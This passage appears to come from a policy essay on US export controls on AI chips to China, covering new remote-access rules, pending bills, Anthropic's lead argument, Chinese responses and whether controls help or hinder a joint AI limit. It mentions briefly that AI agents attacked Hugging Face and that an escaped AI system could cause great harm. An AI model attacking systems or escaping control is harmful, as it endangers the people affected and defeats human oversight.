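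A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do this have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. Advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is an American company, because officials fear the chips will be diverted to China.

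"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a cluster of that size could reach their draft treaty's limit on new training in 15 days. The rule counts linked data centres together, but a Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites. This gap may be tolerable if the aim is to keep China behind, because frontier training takes far more chips, but the rule would not be good enough for enforcing a treaty like MIRI's.

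Congress may soon go further. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for stronger chip restrictions for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that this was the last approval needed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

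- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allies would have 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

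Enforcement is a separate problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee the same day that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang said Nvidia itself had obeyed the rules. In one case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At 2025 prices, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 80,000 H100s, nearly five times the 17,000 that China could hide if investigators found 98.5% of its chips.

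### Anthropic's argument

Amodei made the case for the controls in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled American ones at an apparently low cost, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that training gets cheaper for everyone each year, that DeepSeek's model roughly fit that trend, and that companies spend the savings on building more capable models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips. He argued that if China could get those chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and that otherwise only the United States and its allies would, at least for a time.

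Amodei worried even about China matching the US in AI. He argued that China could then put more talent and money into military uses and use its large industrial base to take a commanding lead. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critique by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, quotes the passage.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. On a panel with Hassabis, he said he would prefer a slower pace of AI development but saw no way to enforce one on a rival country. He argued that without American chips, China would no longer be a competitor, and he was confident that he and Hassabis could then work out an agreement. In this argument, the controls replace an agreement with China and make one possible among American companies.

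Anthropic's paper followed in May. It argues that Chinese developers have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few chips. They stay close to the frontier through smuggling, overseas data centres and distillation. At the time, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. If Washington closed these routes, it could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic expects AI that transforms the economy and military power to have arrived by then. With that lead, a breakthrough by American companies in 2028 would not reach China until 2029 or 2030. If Washington did nothing, China would be almost level. Companies in both countries would rush their releases, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

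The paper cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened the controls. People sometimes repeat the figure without that condition. The paper also cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That comparison covers only the two companies' output, not the American chips that China already has or rents.

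A rough calculation shows how an 11-fold gap could become a lead of a year or two. China reaches the present American level once better algorithms and additional chips have together multiplied what its compute can do by 11. If algorithms become E times as efficient each year and China's compute grows G-fold, this takes:

12 × ln(11) ÷ ln(E × G) months

| China's compute each year | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 27-fold a year |
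|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 26 months | 9 months |
| Doubles | 16 months | 7 months |
| Quadruples | 12 months | 6 months |

The middle column roughly matches Anthropic's range. The last column applies the top of Cotra's estimate for Anthropic to all companies, and at that faster rate the same advantage in chips gives a lead of less than a year. Both columns assume that China gets each better algorithm as soon as American companies do. Anthropic instead expects the leader to use its extra compute to run more experiments and find better algorithms, which it can keep to itself. The long lead therefore depends on protecting research secrets as well as withholding chips, and Aschenbrenner expected China to steal those secrets unless security improved greatly.

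### Whether controls make China less willing

Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and breaking the two sides' common understandings. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, so Bessent's Treasury was helping to restrict China's access to compute while he spoke for the United States about AI talks.

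Amodei's September essay met a similar response. He wrote that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation, but he also asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to act against smuggling and remote access. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his hope that such measures would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. In the same article, the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang calls the combination of cooperation and restrictions contradictory.

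The official answer came from foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry also responded, calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. That report seems to be mistaken, because the commerce ministry had made almost the same remark about American complaints over distillation on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows.

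Some Chinese critics questioned Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Anthropic wanted protection from cheap Chinese open-source models. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's support for the controls has hurt its interests. Anthropic may both gain from weaker Chinese competitors and lose from annoying Nvidia and the White House, but neither effect is evidence for or against the controls.

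If the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, asked Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Supporters of the controls can answer that the two countries already cooperate to some extent. China's commerce ministry offered constructive talks on AI in the same statement that accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new rule, and the leaders talked about guardrails.

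The controls haven't stopped China from talking, but they might still stop it from accepting a limit. The 2026 talks couldn't show whether they would, because Washington never proposed a limit. How Washington explains the controls may also matter. Chinese leaders would probably dislike any restriction on chips, but one that its supporters defend as a way to widen the American lead is especially hard to present as a safety measure.

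### A wider lead is harder to give up

If the controls work, they widen the American lead, so the United States would also give up more by accepting an equal limit. Under a ceiling at the American level, American companies would have to wait for China to catch up, which would take 18 months instead of seven if the lead were in the middle of Anthropic's range. Under a freeze, China would have to accept staying 18 months behind. In either case, a wider lead moves the two governments' preferred terms further apart.

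Anthropic responds that talks with China about safety go best when the United States has a large advantage, because it can then offer and demand more. The paper gives little evidence for this. The nuclear record is discouraging, since the Baruch Plan failed while the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, and the superpowers signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. These are only two cases, and by the time of the treaty satellites had also made missiles easier to count. But the two countries also opened their AI dialogue in 2026, when the United States led by only months.

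Whether the American lead helps produce an agreement depends partly on which government is reluctant. If Washington would sign an equal limit and Beijing wouldn't, a larger lead could persuade Beijing to sign. But if Washington is reluctant, a larger lead gives it another reason to refuse. Bessent's statements after Shenzhen, which stressed keeping the lead, suggest that American reluctance is at least part of the problem.

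### China's own chip industry

A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which then earns more money to improve its chips. In his CSIS column *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, lists night-vision equipment, commercial satellites, fast computers and encryption among the earlier technologies where overly strict controls encouraged buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives. Those alternatives may be inferior at first, but they can eventually overtake the American product.

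Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, so it would want its own chip industry whatever Washington did. China also can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency, though that executive had an obvious interest in being allowed to buy them.

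The evidence supports Anthropic's case for the next year or two. But Huawei's output can grow even as its share falls. If Nvidia's output tripled between 2026 and 2027 and Huawei's share fell from 4% to 2%, Huawei's output would still have grown by half. The MATCH Act is meant to slow that growth by denying China the machines and servicing its factories need.

A pause might need the controls to work for much longer than a race would. Amodei needs China to be short of chips for three to five years, while powerful AI arrives. Scher and colleagues think the limit they propose might have to last for decades. By then China could be making excellent chips at home, and the limit would still depend on tracking them. Governments could no longer enforce it by stopping supplies from Taiwan, and would need access to Chinese factories. So those who want a long pause have more reason than those who want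 to win a short race to worry that the controls will push China to make its own chips.

### Ding's objections to the timetable

Ding, who teaches at George Washington University, thinks Anthropic's argument depends on an emergency that may not exist. He says he has been hearing since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away. The predicted date has also slipped since Amodei's January 2025 essay, to 2028 in Anthropic's paper.

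Ding's other main objection is that armies are slow to adopt new technology. Anthropic says a government could put a new AI capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten technologies with many uses and found that they spread over decades. Electricity changed armed forces slowly, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He gives the modern example of three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. A whole army would find this much harder. Ding also doesn't expect China to adopt AI unusually fast, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

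Export controls look worse if AI takes ten years to affect national power. Their benefits would come early, when they matter least, and China would have time to build its own chips and supply chains that the US could not restrict.

A reader of Ding's newsletter replied that Ding had barely considered the possibility that AI could improve itself very quickly. Ding wrote a couple of weeks after Anthropic's paper, and events since then have strengthened that reply. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July didn't depend on an army reorganising to use them, and METR's October findings suggest that AI is already speeding up AI research. Ding is more convincing about logistics and conventional weapons, where people still have to buy equipment and change how they work.

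His argument about armies also has little bearing on loss of control. An AI system that escaped could cause great harm even if no government had learned to use it well. Slow military adoption would weaken the case for racing China much more than the case for fearing the AI that either country builds.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer. He quotes Armstrong and colleagues' finding that adding teams to a race reduces the danger in some conditions. But that finding concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead, and in the same model a leader that is further ahead can be more careful. His doubt would have been better supported by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's result that a large lead can make a hostile follower desperate. Ding accepts that the benefits of the controls might outweigh their drawbacks, but he wants Anthropic to acknowledge the drawbacks, including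 the harm to cooperation with China.

### Why someone who wants a pause might support controls

The same restrictions can appeal to people who want nobody to win, partly because they give Washington bargaining power. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies say that the shortage of chips is holding them back, so easier access is one of the few things Washington could offer in exchange for inspections and a limit on AI's capabilities. China would still have uses for more chips under such a limit, because hospitals, factories and offices need computing power to run existing models. However, those chips would add to what Davidson calls the dry tinder if the agreement collapsed. Washington could reduce this danger by supplying only chips that stayed at inspected sites.

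Bargaining power is useful only to a government willing to trade it away, and the power that chip controls provide will probably shrink as Huawei improves. A government that planned to exchange the controls for a limit should therefore start negotiating soon, while one that wanted to win the race would keep them for as long as they hurt China. Congress may make an exchange harder. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, its ban on Blackwell sales will last until at least the middle of 2028, and Congress will be able to block licences for other chips. That would make American threats to withhold chips more credible, but a president's promise to supply them less credible.

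Beijing also could not wait for the Democrats to take over. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, backs all three bills. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, quotes her asking why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for profit.

Controls could also reduce the number of developers an agreement would have to bind. If large clusters of advanced chips spread to dozens of countries, the United States and China would have to persuade or pressure all of them to join. The new licence requirements for Singapore, Brazil and the others could slow this spread, although Washington introduced them to stop diversion to China. An agreement would still need China's consent, which matters most.

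Enforcing export controls could also make a treaty easier to verify. Warren wants the government to be able to tell which country every exported chip goes to, and the Chip Security Act would require something close to that. Days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would make many of its cloud customers outside the United States install software that can track its processors for government audits. Treaty inspectors could use the same records, so they would start with a partial register instead of having to build one in 120 days, as the MIRI draft requires.

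But a strict ban can also make chips harder to trace. Nvidia's sales records show which Chinese companies buy from it openly, while a company that buys from a smuggler has good reason to hide its chips. For an inspector, a smaller number of smuggled chips might be worse than a larger number of legal ones with trackers. Ding also warns that tighter controls could undermine cooperation on checks built into the chips. Chinese officials might suspect that an American tracking device was meant to spy on them or switch their chips off.

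These reasons are strongest if the controls are well enforced and negotiations begin soon. If chips keep getting past them and nobody makes an offer, the controls provoke China and do little to help a future inspector.

### The order on Anthropic's own models

In June 2026, the month after Anthropic's paper urged Washington to promote exports of American AI, the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Reinsch uses the case to illustrate a general problem with export controls. Dangerous technology reaches adversaries if controls are too loose, but if they are too tight, the company loses money it needs for its next product and foreign customers turn to another supplier, which in AI could well be Chinese. Reinsch expected Anthropic to satisfy the government with better cyber defences and more testing, but doubted that any technical fix would last.

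The order showed that Washington could act against a leading developer on security grounds, which is encouraging for anyone who wants binding limits. But an export control restricts who can get a product and doesn't stop the company from making a more powerful one. The danger that most worries Tegmark or Hubinger could arise in an American laboratory from a model no foreigner had used.

Reinsch compares the contest to a marathon, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping the other runner, and concludes that running faster has always been the better answer. Someone who expects the race to end with people losing control of AI would consider speeding up the worst option. That person might accept export controls as a temporary way to slow China, but would want the United States to slow down as well.

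### Telling a race from a joint limit

A government can use identical chip restrictions to win a race or to prepare an agreement. Its other commitments show which it has in mind:

| Question | If the aim is to win | If the aim is a joint limit |
|---|---|---|
| What do American companies do with a longer lead? | Build more capable models | Slow down and work on safety |
| What would end the controls? | A victory that China can't reverse | China accepting limits and inspections |
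| Whose chips does the government track? | Those it sells abroad | Its own as well |
| What does it offer China? | A share of the benefits if China stays behind | A limit that binds both countries |

Anthropic's May paper fits the middle column better. It recommends closing the loopholes, stopping distillation and exporting more American AI. All three would strengthen the American position, and none would limit an American company. The paper supports talks with China on safety, but describes the competition as having no finish line. Amodei's later essays move towards the last column on the first question, since he now wants American companies to slow down and has asked for laws requiring it. He is less specific about what China would have to do to get the controls lifted.

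The American government has made even fewer commitments. It has tightened the controls without offering China any terms for relaxing them, and Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". The government could show a different intention, without slowing American companies down, by tracking chips in American data centres under the same rules as those abroad. Officials might worry that this would show China which sites to sabotage, but satellites can already see the largest ones. China would still have to decide whether to open its own data centres in return, and that decision would be better evidence of its intentions than its complaints about export controls.
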